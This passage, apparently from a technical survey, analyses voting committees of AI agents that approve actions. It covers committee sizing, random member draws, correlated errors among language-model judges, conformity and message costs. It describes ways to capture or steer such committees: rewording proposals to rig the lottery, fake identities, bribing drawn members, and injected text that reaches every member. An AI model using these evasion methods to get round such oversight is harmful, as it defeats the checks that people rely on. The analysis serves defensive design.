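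In *Tail-Hammer*, David, Lavagnino and colleagues (2026) calculate exact probabilities for anonymous voting committees. Granström and Olsson reproduce their committee sizes for a pool that is 30% faulty and a failure probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. If every honest participant receives all the votes, and the only requirement is that any accepted result has at least one honest supporter, the committee needs 828 members and a threshold of 481 votes in a pool of a billion, or 763 members and 441 votes in a pool of 10,000. If an attacker can delay messages and show different votes to different participants, the committee for the pool of a billion needs 4,540 members and 3,688 votes.

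Under the larger threshold, a committee of 4,540 needs 3,688 votes but has only about 3,178 honest members on average, so almost every decision fails if the faulty members refuse to vote. As Granström and Olsson describe it, the method checks that the whole committee, including faulty members, is unlikely to be smaller than the quorum. It may suit a system for detecting tampered records, which should stop when votes are missing, but it is a poor model for a committee that has to keep approving actions.

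Granström and Olsson reduce the committee from 828 to 249 and the quorum from 481 to 74. They treat the quorum as a random sample from the committee, so with 30% of agents faulty, the chance that all 74 are faulty is 0.3⁷⁴, or about 2⁻¹²⁸. But a committee of 249 has about 75 faulty members on average. If a counter accepts a proposal as soon as 74 approvals arrive, the faulty members can supply all of them in about half of committee draws. The smaller sizes therefore do not work for a committee that counts approvals up to a threshold. To handle a server that withholds votes, Granström and Olsson add a minimum number of votes that each participant must receive. They found that the sizes they had optimised separately do not always leave room for this minimum.

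### Adding the honest members' mistakes

The calculations so far assume that honest members always vote correctly. That is reasonable for Algorand, where a member mostly checks signatures and account balances, but agents judging a text sometimes make mistakes. The simplest way to include such errors is to treat them as independent, so that one honest member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Errors by agents that share a model are probably correlated, which would make the true risks higher.

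Take the committee of four again, with τ = 3 and 15 faulty agents among 50, and let each honest member misjudge a proposal 10% of the time. A harmful proposal now passes if the faulty members and the mistaken honest ones reach three approvals between them:

| Faulty members drawn | Probability of the draw | Chance that a harmful proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 42.6% | 2.8% |
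| 2 | 27.1% | 19% |
| 3 or 4 | 7.5% | 100% |

Weighting each chance by the probability of its draw gives 13.9%, nearly double the 7.5% for capture alone. Most of the increase comes from committees with two faulty members, which need only one honest member to make a mistake. If the faulty members always refuse good proposals, those proposals fail 47.4% of the time instead of 34.6%.

In a large pool, independent errors by honest agents have the same effect as a larger faulty share. If 20% of the agents are faulty and the honest ones wrongly reject a good proposal 10% of the time, an average of 28% of members refuse it (20% + 0.8 × 10%). With τ at two thirds, the proposal fails once about a third of the committee refuses. By the bound, keeping that risk to one in a million takes 2,429 members, compared with 389 if honest members never err. With a trusted counter and a simple majority, honest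 errors raise the required size only from 77 to 143. A group whose members often make mistakes therefore has a strong reason to use a trusted counter, since the lower threshold tolerates many more honest errors.

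## Drawing the members so that nobody can predict or steer the draw

The calculated odds of a captured or blocked committee are correct only if the draw is random and the list of agents is sound. An attacker who can predict the draw can wait for a favourable committee before submitting a harmful proposal. Filling the list with its own agents would give an attacker a favourable committee on most draws.

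### A draw by one operator

If one company runs all the agents, ordinary code can draw the members with a cryptographic random generator. The code should lock the proposal's text before the draw, so that nobody can tailor the text to the committee. A language model should not pick the members, because an injected instruction could steer its choice. Drawing by code is enough when the danger comes from crashes or injected text, since a compromised agent has no access to the generator.

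Signed votes aren't enough when the agents' owners distrust each other and one of them runs the lottery, because they let anyone repeat the count but not detect a rigged draw. That owner could draw ten committees, discard nine and publish the one with the most members friendly to it, and the published record would look normal.

### Members that draw their own tickets

A verifiable random function removes the need for a trusted operator. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *RFC 9381*, a technical specification, describe it as a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone with the matching public key can check. Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, in *Algorand*, the paper that introduced the blockchain, use it to let each user find out privately whether it has a seat. For a group of 50 agents with equal chances and an average committee of ten, the method works as follows:

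1. Keys. Each agent creates a secret key and a public key. The public keys go on the list of agents before anyone knows the seed.
2. Seed. The group obtains a fresh public random number.
3. Ticket. Each agent's code applies the function to the seed and the role, such as "committee member, question 12, attempt 1". The result is a number, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a proof. The agent can't choose the number, because its key and the input fix it.
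4. Cut-off. An agent with a ticket below 0.2 is on the committee. The others do nothing.
5. Proof. A member sends its vote together with its ticket and proof. Recipients check them against the seed, the role and the member's public key.

*A Fair and Lightweight Consensus Algorithm for IoT* (Vavilis, Niavis and Loupos, 2025) uses nearly the same lottery for networks of small connected devices, except that high tickets win, so a cut-off of 0.9 selects about 10% of the devices.

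Agents exchange no messages before the vote, but the committee's size varies. With 50 agents and a cut-off of 0.2, about one draw in ten produces fewer than seven members, so a proposal that needs seven approvals fails even if everyone is honest. The variation also helps an attacker. If 15 of the 50 agents are faulty, they get seven or more seats in 1.8% of draws, compared with 0.45% when the committee always has ten members. Taking the ten lowest tickets would keep the size at ten, but every agent would first have to publish its ticket, which would reveal the members before they voted.

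The seed also needs protection from manipulation. In Algorand, the user who proposes a block also computes the next seed by applying its own verifiable random function to the previous seed and the round number. If the block is invalid, everyone hashes the previous seed instead. A hostile proposer can calculate both results and publish an invalid block if the fallback suits it better. Gilad and colleagues limit this by changing the seed only once every 1,000 rounds.

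A seed that lasts this long is dangerous for a small committee. Each agent can calculate its own tickets for every coming round, so an attacker with 15 agents can add up their seats in advance and submit a harmful proposal in a round where they hold seven. Algorand can accept this risk because its committees are large. Gilad and colleagues calculate that if honest users hold 80% of the money, the chance that a committee averaging 2,000 seats has too few honest members or too many faulty ones is about five in a billion. A committee of ten needs a seed that nobody knows until the proposal's text is final.

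### A seed from threshold signatures

*DMAS-Guard* draws its committees with a random beacon, a source of public random numbers that no single party controls. The beacon relies on BLS signatures, a type of digital signature that several parties can produce together. The manuscript describes it in a few sentences, but such a beacon generally works like this:

1. The agents jointly create a signing key in n shares, so that no agent ever holds the whole key.
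2. For each draw, agents use their shares to sign a message that identifies the question and the attempt. Each sends its partial signature to a collector.
3. The collector combines t valid partial signatures into a full one. Any t of them give exactly the same result.
4. Everyone hashes the full signature to get the seed, and code uses the seed to pick m members from the list.

The number t has to be larger than f, or the faulty agents could compute every future seed by themselves. It can be at most n − f, or the faulty agents could stop the lottery by withholding their shares. If 15 of 50 agents are faulty, t can be anything from 16 to 35. *DMAS-Guard* does not give a value for t.

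The manuscript also leaves the beacon out of its cost formula. It claims that the number of messages grows only in proportion to n, because a small committee does the voting. With a committee of four, the vote takes eight messages: four requests from the proposer and four replies. If t is 16, the collector needs partial signatures from 15 other agents, which takes at least 30 messages, or up to 98 if it asks all 49 others in case some don't answer. The total is still proportional to n, but the draw takes several times as many messages as the vote. If the agents don't trust a collector and send their partial signatures to each other, the count rises to 50 × 49 = 2,450 and grows with the square of n. These messages are short and need no model call, so they add delay but little expense.

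A group can combine the two methods by taking the seed from the beacon and letting each agent compute its own ticket. This prevents any proposer from choosing between seeds and keeps the members secret.

### Retrying and withholding

An attacker can easily steer a lottery if they can change the input and see the result before committing to it. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, a preprint by Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026), describes this problem in a different lottery, where computers earn the right to add a block by answering users' queries with a model. If the ticket were a hash of several answers, an attacker with 20 answers could try more than a million subsets and publish one that won. Wong and colleagues prevent this by deriving the randomness for each answer from the hash of the previous answer, so changing the selection requires running the model again.

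In a committee lottery, the proposal's wording can play the same role. If each ticket depends on the seed and the text, a proposer that already knows the seed can keep rewording a harmful proposal and recalculating its 15 agents' tickets until they hold seven seats. Each try has a 1.8% chance of success, so this takes about 55 rewordings on average, and the proposer doesn't have to send any messages.

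An agent could steer the draw even more easily if it could create its key after seeing the seed, since it would need only about five tries to get a ticket below 0.2. Gilad and colleagues therefore accept only keys that were on the ledger well before the seed, and suggest a gap of perhaps a day or a week. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking that strangers' computers run a model correctly, applies the same principle to its spot checks by drawing the positions to check only after the computers have committed to their results.

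A proposer that collects the beacon's partial signatures learns the committee first, so it can also retry by abandoning the attempt if the members don't suit its aims. Agents should therefore sign only one draw per question and attempt number, and an abandoned draw should count towards the limit on attempts. Abandoned draws, near-identical proposals from one agent and keys registered just before a seed are signs of retrying.

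Withholding matters most in simpler lotteries, such as one where every agent commits to a secret number, then all reveal their numbers and code adds them up. If the code skips missing numbers and the 15 faulty agents reveal last, they can choose among 2¹⁵ = 32,768 results by each revealing or withholding its number. At a 0.45% chance of capture per draw, about 150 of those results would let them capture the committee. The missing numbers are visible in the record, but an agent can always blame its connection. Threshold signatures remove the choice because any t shares produce the same signature.

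### Fake identities and stake

Even a perfectly random draw gives bad committees if one operator controls too much of the list. Suppose a committee of ten needs seven approvals, and one operator runs five of the 50 agents on the list. The operator can't capture a committee with only five votes. But if it registers another 50 agents under invented names, which is called a Sybil attack, it controls 55 of 100 agents and captures about a quarter of all committees.

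Credentials alone don't stop an attacker from inventing agents, since every invented agent can have a valid one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a swarm of individually valid identities among its threats. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, notes that an attacker can create thousands of agents at almost no cost. It gives newcomers a minimal voting weight until others have approved their work. But a thousand newcomers still have a thousand times the minimum, so the design also calls for measures outside the reputation system, such as limits on the rate of registration.

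*Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties each agent to a verified legal person or company, which makes new identities costly. A company could still register many agents, so the lottery should give each owner the same number of tickets however many agents it runs. Software must also check an agent's credential every time the agent answers. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that software often identifies an agent only by its place in the workflow. When the software retries a failed call, any process that answers from that place can pass as the agent.

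A burst of registrations or a suspicious voting pattern may reveal fake agents. In *Fortytwo* (2025), a network whose nodes rank each other's answers, the software records how often node A ranks node B in the top half. With random rankings, this would happen slightly more than half the time. If the rate is well above that, A's support for B counts for less. This test can wrongly flag honest nodes as colluding, because most honest nodes will also rank a node that answers well in their top half. Comparing A's rankings of B with other nodes' rankings of B would be fairer.

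Blockchains usually weight the lottery by money rather than by identity. Algorand, for example, draws units of currency. A user with 100 units and a 1% chance per unit expects one seat, even after splitting the money among ten accounts. Fake accounts therefore gain nothing, but users with more money expect more seats. Gilad and colleagues compare the 20% share that an attacker would need with the wealth of the richest 0.1% of Americans, about 300,000 people who would have to collude. But in a group of 50 agents, one company might easily hold 20% of the stake.

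Stake weighting has a further drawback when members must use judgement. A rich agent can win several seats, and if it holds three of the ten and makes one model call for all three votes, one mistake counts three times. The committee's records should therefore show the number of different owners as well as the number of seats.

Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Proof of Commitment*, note that money and computing power can be divided among any number of identities at almost no extra cost. They propose basing influence partly on human time, by having a person solve short tasks for each identity in every period, such as a day. Keeping 50 identities active would then take 50 times the effort of one. They tested this only in simulations. It also depends on tasks that people can do quickly and machines can't, and they acknowledge that automation may weaken this assumption.

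### Attacks on members after the draw

An adaptive adversary waits for the draw and then attacks the members. It may flood a member's connection, bribe the member's operator or send the member a message with hidden instructions. With *DMAS-Guard*'s beacon, everyone can work out the full committee as soon as the signature is complete. *DMAS-Guard* claims only that the beacon prevents targeted attacks prepared in advance. Members remain exposed while their models work, which can take several minutes.

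Self-selection hides the members until their votes arrive. In Algorand, each member also sends only one message, and a new lottery fills the committee for the next step. Attacking a member after its vote therefore doesn't change that step's result. Gilad and colleagues could replace the members at every step because members need no private information except their keys. An agent committee can also replace its members at every step if each request contains everything a member needs to judge it.

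Secrecy is easy to lose, though. If a member fetches evidence from a website the attacker runs, the visit reveals that it is a member, so code should supply a stored copy. A dishonest member can also use its proof to show a briber that it has a seat. Secrecy also gives little protection when most of the pool is drawn. Vavilis and colleagues let only agents with a high reputation vote, and in their experiments 15 devices qualified for a committee of 11, so an attacker could reach every member by targeting all 15.

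Keeping one committee for many decisions gives an attacker more time to find and corrupt its members. *VeriLLM* draws new verifiers periodically so that control of one set doesn't last, but drawing a new committee for each decision leaves an attacker even less time.

Members' old signing keys remain a danger after the vote. The Algorand Foundation's *Pixel*, a summary of research on committee signatures, describes an attacker who corrupts members after they have certified a block and uses their keys to certify a different one. With enough old keys, an attacker could likewise forge a committee's approval of an action it never saw. Gilad and colleagues suggest that users commit to a series of keys in advance and delete each key before sending the message it signed, but they left this to future work.

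### Text that reaches every possible committee

An attacker doesn't need to know who the members are if all of them will read text the attacker wrote. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* claims that drawing five validators with a verifiable random function makes it impossible for attackers to predict or target them, but those validators may all have to read the same web page. In *DMAS-Guard*, every member judges the proposal against the same shared context.

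Random drawing gives no protection against text that works on every agent, because all 50 agents count as faulty and the attacker captures every committee. Drawing again doesn't help, since the new members read the same text. If the text works on only 30 of the 50, perhaps because those 30 run the same model, the attacker captures 36% of committees of ten with τ = 7. Random drawing therefore helps only to the extent that some agents resist the text, and it helps little if most don't.

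In an open network, nobody may know how many agents would resist an attack. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, that no organisation can observe how many other agents rely on the same models. In their hypothetical example, an attacker compromises one popular tool and within hours reaches agents at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with each other. GenLayer argues that a mix of models makes it far less likely that one malicious input fools a majority, but gives no measurements. A lottery cannot settle whether members running different models make different errors.

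As with shared document stores, a designer can limit the damage by splitting the sources. If code randomly assigns each agent one of four independent sources, one poisoned source reaches about 12 of the 50 agents. But honest members with different evidence will disagree more often and block more good proposals. Reid and colleagues recommend treating whatever a remote tool returns as untrusted and removing anything that looks like an instruction. They also suggest that publishers sign their tools, which shows where a tool came from but not that its output is safe.

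Members all have to read the same proposal because they vote on it. A format with a few fixed fields leaves a hostile proposer little room to hide instructions, but a free-text proposal exposes every member's model to whatever the attacker writes.

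## Checking that honest members do not make the same mistakes

A fair draw limits how many faulty agents reach a committee. But a committee with no faulty members can still approve a harmful proposal if enough members misjudge it the same way, as the quorum did in the service account example. The limits on f do not cover these epistemic faults.

### Coherent and dispersive faults

He and Yu classify epistemic faults by their effect on the vote. When faults are coherent, honest members approve the same bad proposal, so their mistaken approvals add up and may reach τ. When faults are dispersive, some members wrongly reject a good proposal, while others abstain or answer too late. These mistakes support no single bad result, but they can keep a good proposal from passing.

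The form of the vote affects whether mistaken members agree on a wrong answer or split between several. If five of seven members misjudge a harmful proposal in a yes-or-no vote, all five approve it, because yes is the only wrong answer. If the seven write their own answers, the five may each give a different wrong answer, and none gets enough support.

He and Yu prove that no rule for counting votes can exclude coherent faults by itself. The same members could cast the same signed votes for the same change in two computing clusters, where the change is safe in one but harmful in the other because of a fact that no member took into account. A rule that uses only votes and signatures must make the same decision in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. A guarantee therefore needs something more, such as a check in code, a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a measured limit on how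 many honest members approve a bad proposal together.

They also show that adding copies of one model cannot reduce some risks. Suppose a misleading document makes every copy approve a bad proposal, and the copies have enough votes to pass it. The risk of a wrong decision is then at least the probability of meeting such a document, however many copies there are. The proofs are short and elementary, and the preprint reports no experiments.

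### Condorcet's jury theorem and its condition

The usual argument for asking several members is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by simple majority. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the group's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original assumptions, which include that voters are equally competent and that neither other voters nor outside factors influence them.

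Independence is the hardest of these to satisfy. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that the benefit of a larger group can shrink or even reverse if voters share sources of information or follow the same opinion leaders. *DMAS-Guard* relies on a larger committee to outvote mistakes, and GenLayer relies on a mix of models to resist an input that fools one of them. Both approaches need errors to be at least partly independent.

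Suppose each member wrongly approves a harmful proposal 20% of the time. The table shows how often the proposal passes if the members' errors are independent, and how often it passes if all members are right or wrong together in half of the cases.

| Committee | Independent errors | Shared errors in half of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 members, 3 approvals needed | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| 13 members, 9 approvals needed | 0.017% | 10.0% |

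In the half with shared errors, the whole committee is wrong 20% of the time, which adds 10 percentage points to the overall risk at any committee size. Only the other half benefits from more members. Going from four members to 13 more than triples the number of model calls and lowers the overall risk from 11.4% to 10.0%.

Each member is wrong 20% of the time in both columns, so measuring each member's error rate would not reveal the difference. The designer has to test the members on the same proposals and compare their mistakes.

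### How often models make the same mistakes

The usual measure is the correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same questions. In the example with shared errors, it is 0.5. A formula from survey statistics, due to Kish, turns the average correlation ρ among k voters into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

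Thirteen members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 13/7, or about 1.9, independent votes, and adding more members with the same correlation cannot raise the total above two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

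All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They answered unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them. The other 29 were coherent mistakes, in which all nine models gave the same wrong answer, so they would have passed even a unanimous vote. On the remaining 22 of the 51 pairs the mistakes were dispersive, with the models split between the two wrong answers.

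People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so some of these "errors" are departures from majority opinion. Allowing for the difficulty of each pair in Kohli's estimate of independent voting explained only about 7% of the shortfall. The models did no better when comparing two answers to a question, where the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

Two other panels did somewhat better. The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5 votes, even when all ten agreed. The 21 judges for e-commerce data in *SynthAVE* (2026) were worth about 2.6. Because the first panel exceeded 2.6 votes, Kohli's suggested ceiling of about that number does not hold for every panel of current models, but none of the three panels came close to its nominal size.

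Results also vary on whether a majority beats the best single model. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its judges. In all of Kohli's tests, the best model matched the panel or beat it by up to 6.5 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

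These results don't show that a single model is safer than a committee. A designer can identify the best model only by testing models on questions with known answers, and an attacker then needs to mislead only that model. A committee still helps protect against unresponsive members, injected text and hostile operators, as long as its designer doesn't expect it to be as accurate as a group of independent voters.

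Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) compared models' answers on public leaderboards. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

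The models' accuracy affected how many wrong answers they shared more than whether they came from the same company. Kim and colleagues' regression for the first leaderboard predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share about 74% of their wrong answers. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so this doesn't mean that they are wrong together more often, and some of the agreement may come from questions whose official answer is mistaken. Still, a designer who replaces weak members with strong ones should not expect their remaining errors to be more independent.

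In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family (a line of related models, usually from one developer) and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, a committee of ten is equivalent to 1.7 independent votes if all members come from one family, 2.4 if two come from each of five families and 2.5 if all ten come from different families. Mixing families therefore adds less than one vote, and most of that gain comes from the first few families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that family, prompt style and training seed did not by themselves explain the shared errors.

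*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77 on average, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The typical range it cites for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from other work that used different questions.

### Leaving room for shared mistakes in the threshold

The average correlation between members' errors is not enough to choose τ. Suppose three members each wrongly approve 20 of 100 harmful proposals, and any two of them approve eight of the same ones, so the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.25. If all three approve the same eight, both a unanimous vote and a majority vote pass eight harmful proposals. If each pair approves a different eight, a unanimous vote passes none, but a majority vote passes 24.

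He and Yu therefore count how many honest members are wrong together. Take a committee of m members and let x be the largest number of faulty members that the designer allows for. Let e be the largest number of honest members likely to approve the same bad proposal, and u the largest number likely to fail to support a good one. The threshold τ then has to meet three conditions:

- Bad proposals fall short: τ > x + e.
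- Two contradictory proposals cannot both pass: 2τ − m > x.
- Good proposals can pass: τ ≤ m − x − u.

The second condition doesn't contain e, because an honest member that misjudges a proposal still signs only one vote. If e and u are both zero, the conditions reduce to the classical 3f + 1 rule for the committee.

He and Yu illustrate this with invented numbers for a committee of seven that allows for one faulty member. They assume e = 5 and u = 2 if all seven members run the same model. The threshold τ would then have to be 7 to stop bad proposals and at most 4 to let good ones through, so no threshold works. If the committee uses three model families with different prompts and sources, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and only τ = 5 works. With a trusted counter, the second condition no longer applies, so τ could also be 4.

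The designer estimates e and u by giving the committee proposals whose correct outcome is already known. For each harmful proposal, code counts how many honest members approved it. Repeated runs help separate a chance slip from a mistake that a model makes every time. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), for example, each model answers every question five times. For each question, the analysis compares all 25 pairs of answers from two models and counts the pairs with the same wrong answer.

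A small test can't show that a risk is very low. If the committee never exceeds e on 500 harmful test proposals, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such tests without a failure. An attacker can also look for the kinds of proposal on which the committee does worst, so an average over routine proposals may understate the risk. He and Yu recommend that estimates expire, typically after 30 days, or immediately if a model, document collection or tool changes.

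### Agents that copy a visible majority

Members may also share a mistake because they see each other's votes. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for such conformity, describes agents that abandon correct judgments to agree with the majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong group in about 32% of the critical trials. In the paper's version, a model sees seven earlier participants give the same wrong answer and then must answer without writing out any reasoning.

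According to *CONCAT* (2026), which reviews earlier work, repeated wrong answers can lead a model to abandon a correct one, but larger models and initially confident models are less susceptible. Even strong models can be affected. Lee and colleagues' GPT-5.6 Sol agents did worse after exchanging messages with adversaries.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that copying raises accuracy when the early majority is right and produces confident errors when it is wrong. Copied votes are a problem for a committee because they look like extra evidence.

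In a simple model, seven members vote in turn on a harmful proposal that needs five approvals to pass. Each member, judging alone, wrongly approves it 20% of the time. If they vote without seeing each other's votes, the proposal passes 0.47% of the time. Suppose instead that each member sees the earlier votes and follows the majority once one side leads by two. If the first two members both approve, which happens 4% of the time, the other five copy them. Approvals can also take a two-vote lead later, so the proposal passes 5.7% of the time overall, about 12 times as often as when members can't see earlier votes.

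A committee can prevent members from copying each other's votes by hiding the votes until all members have voted. Under commit–reveal voting, each member first publishes a hash of its vote combined with a long random number. After the deadline, members publish the votes and the numbers, and code checks them against the hashes. Without the random number, anyone could hash "approve" and "reject" and see which one matched. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8033, a proposed Ethereum standard for councils of agents that uses this method.

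If a member never reveals its vote, the code should not count it as an approval. Hiding votes rules out early rejection, because nobody can see that three members have rejected the proposal until the deadline passes. A trusted counter can avoid this delay by receiving the votes privately and stopping as soon as the outcome is certain.

Hiding members' votes from each other doesn't remove mistakes they already share. Kohli's nine models judged every item separately, but together they were still worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

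### Choosing members by their past mistakes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, an earlier preprint by He and Yu, selects members whose past mistakes overlap little. It is a design for approving changes to cloud computing systems. For each proposed change, it works roughly as follows:

1. Code gives the change a risk score based on how much it affects, how hard it is to undo and how sensitive the data is.
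2. Code looks up how strongly the errors of each pair of available members correlated in earlier tests on similar changes. Without evidence to the contrary, it assumes that members running the same model may always fail together.
3. It adds members one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. It skips anyone whose correlation with an existing member exceeds a limit, which is stricter for riskier changes.
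4. The members vote separately. Code weights each approval by the member's record and its confidence, adjusted for past accuracy. Members in key roles, such as a security auditor, can veto the change.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 400 invented changes that they had not used to set it up. Of these, 250 were safe, 120 harmful and 30 ambiguous. The table leaves out the ambiguous ones.

| Method | Harmful changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
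|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in code | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent checks its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| *Semantic Quorum Assurance* | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Each harmful change went through five runs, so 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 runs. Copies of one model were no better at stopping harmful changes than the agent that checked its own proposal, which fits the argument that copies make the same mistakes.

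Some of the improvement may come from stronger members rather than from diversity, because the copies all ran a small, fast model while the mixed committees could include two frontier models. The members' roles also mattered. When He and Yu replaced the specialist instructions with generic ones, the committee approved 14.8% of harmful changes.

The correlation estimates are based on little data. The calibration set had 100 changes, of which 30 were harmful, spread over three areas of work. A member that approved 18.5% of the harmful changes would make about six such mistakes, or two per area, which is too few to tell whether two members tend to make the same ones. He and Yu warn that correlations between pairs can miss failures that appear only when three or more model families fail together. In a simulation where they made the members' failures fully correlated, approvals of harmful changes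 rose to 8.4%.

### Random drawing within model families

Choosing members for diversity conflicts with drawing them at random. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* selects members by a fixed calculation and uses a pseudorandom number only to break ties, so that the system that carries out the change can repeat the calculation and check that the right members voted. But anyone with the same information can also work out the committee before submitting a proposal, so the design loses the protection of a random draw.

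Preferring unusual members can also help an attacker join the committee. The selection rule favours an agent, honest or hostile, that errs on different questions from the others, because its correlation with them is low. He and Yu limit this danger by having one operator manage the list of members and by first ranking members on their record, but an open group has no such operator.

Drawing at random within each model family could combine the two aims. Code would sort the agents by family, give each family a fixed number of seats and use the public seed to fill them. Neither *DMAS-Guard*, which draws from the whole group, nor *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, which selects by rule, tests this, but arithmetic shows how much depends on the number of seats per family.

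Suppose 30 agents in a group of 50 run one model and the other 20 run four different models, five agents each. A committee of ten needs seven approvals. As calculated earlier, an injected text that works on the 30 gives the attacker 36% of committees drawn from the whole group. If the large family instead gets six seats and each small family gets one, the text reaches only six members, one short of τ. Every agent still has a one-in-five chance of a seat, so an attacker gains no seats on average by registering agents in one family instead of another. However, one faulty or mistaken member among the other four is enough to pass the proposal.

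Seats should be proportional to family size, with enough families that none comes near τ by itself. If each family had two seats, the text would reach only two members, but an agent in a small family would have a 40% chance of a seat, compared with under 7% for one in the large family. If the group's 15 faulty agents were all in the small families, with four in each of three families and three in the fourth, they would capture 32% of committees, while they would capture 0.45% in a draw from the whole group. The group also needs a way to check which model an agent runs, or a hostile operator can claim whichever family suits it.

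### A check against outside evidence

Mixing model families, hiding votes and choosing members carefully all make shared mistakes rarer, but the committee still cannot use them to determine whether a proposal is safe. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus. The proof about counting votes by He and Yu also supports this conclusion.

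The most useful check tests for the fact that would make the proposal harmful. Before an agent deletes a backup, for example, code can try to restore the database from another copy. This test doesn't depend on any model's judgement, so it can fail a proposal that every member has approved. It should also use a different source of evidence from the proposer's. He and Yu point out that shared evidence can outweigh any difference between models, because members that read the same outdated record may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

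Code checks only the conditions its author thought to include. The fixed rules in He and Yu's test rejected few safe changes but approved more than a third of the harmful ones, because they checked the form of the request and not the circumstances. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* includes a sample request to delete old backup files, on the condition that at least one backup volume still exists. That condition would hold even if every file on the volume were deleted and no usable backup remained, because the volume itself would still exist.

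## Counting messages, tokens and time, and escalating disputes

More members, a mix of model families and checks against outside evidence all make a committee safer, but they all add expense or delay. Designers of classical protocols mostly tried to send fewer messages. In a committee of agents, the votes are short, and most of the cost comes from the text a model must read before voting.

### How many messages a decision takes

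The number of messages depends on which agents must send messages to which others. The table gives the counts for n = 50 agents and committees of m = 4.

| Step | Formula | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sends its vote to every other agent | n(n − 1) | 2,450 |
| One trusted counter asks every other agent and gets a reply | 2(n − 1) | 98 |
| Committee members send their votes to each other | m(m − 1) | 12 |
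| Each agent's own proposal goes to m reviewers, who reply | 2nm | 400 |
| One agent tells all the others the outcome | n − 1 | 49 |
| Every member tells every agent outside the committee | m(n − m) | 184 |

The first row applies when there is no trusted vote counter, as in the last two phases of Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance. With a trusted counter, the total is about 2n messages even if all n agents vote, so a single proposal doesn't need a committee to avoid a quadratic message count. The committee still saves model calls, because four agents judge the proposal instead of 49.

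The number of messages grows quadratically again when each of n agents sends its answer to all the others. Giving each answer to m reviewers replaces n(n − 1) messages with 2nm. *DMAS-Guard* presents this as a drop from quadratic to linear growth, which is correct if m stays the same as the group grows. That assumption is realistic in a large pool, where the safe committee size depends mainly on the faulty share. It fails in a group of 50 with 15 faulty agents, where keeping the faulty members below one third takes a committee of 46. The formula then gives 4,600 messages, more than the 2,450 needed when every agent writes to all the others.

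### A lower bound, and how random choices get below it

Dolev and Reischuk proved in the 1980s that a deterministic protocol, one that makes no random choices, can't avoid the square. If f agents may be faulty, honest agents must in the worst case send more than (f/2)² messages, even with signatures. The proof cuts one agent off from the rest. Suppose one of 50 agents broadcasts "approve" or "reject" to the others, and up to 16 agents may be faulty. Compare two runs of the same protocol:

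1. The sender is honest and broadcasts "approve". Eight other agents are faulty. They send each other nothing, and each ignores the first eight messages it receives, but they otherwise follow the protocol. If honest agents send these eight at most 64 messages in total, at least one of them, P, receives no more than eight. P ignores them all and behaves like an agent that has heard nothing.
2. P is now honest, and the agents that wrote to it in the first run, at most eight, are faulty. They leave out their messages to P and do everything else as before. The other seven agents from the first run are still faulty and behave as they did then, so there are at most 15 faulty agents. P really hears nothing and has to fall back on a default, say "reject". The remaining honest agents see exactly what they saw in the first run and decide "approve".

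If the default were "approve", the sender would broadcast "reject" and the same thing would happen. To prevent this, honest agents must send more than 64 messages, and this minimum grows with the square of n if the faulty share stays the same.

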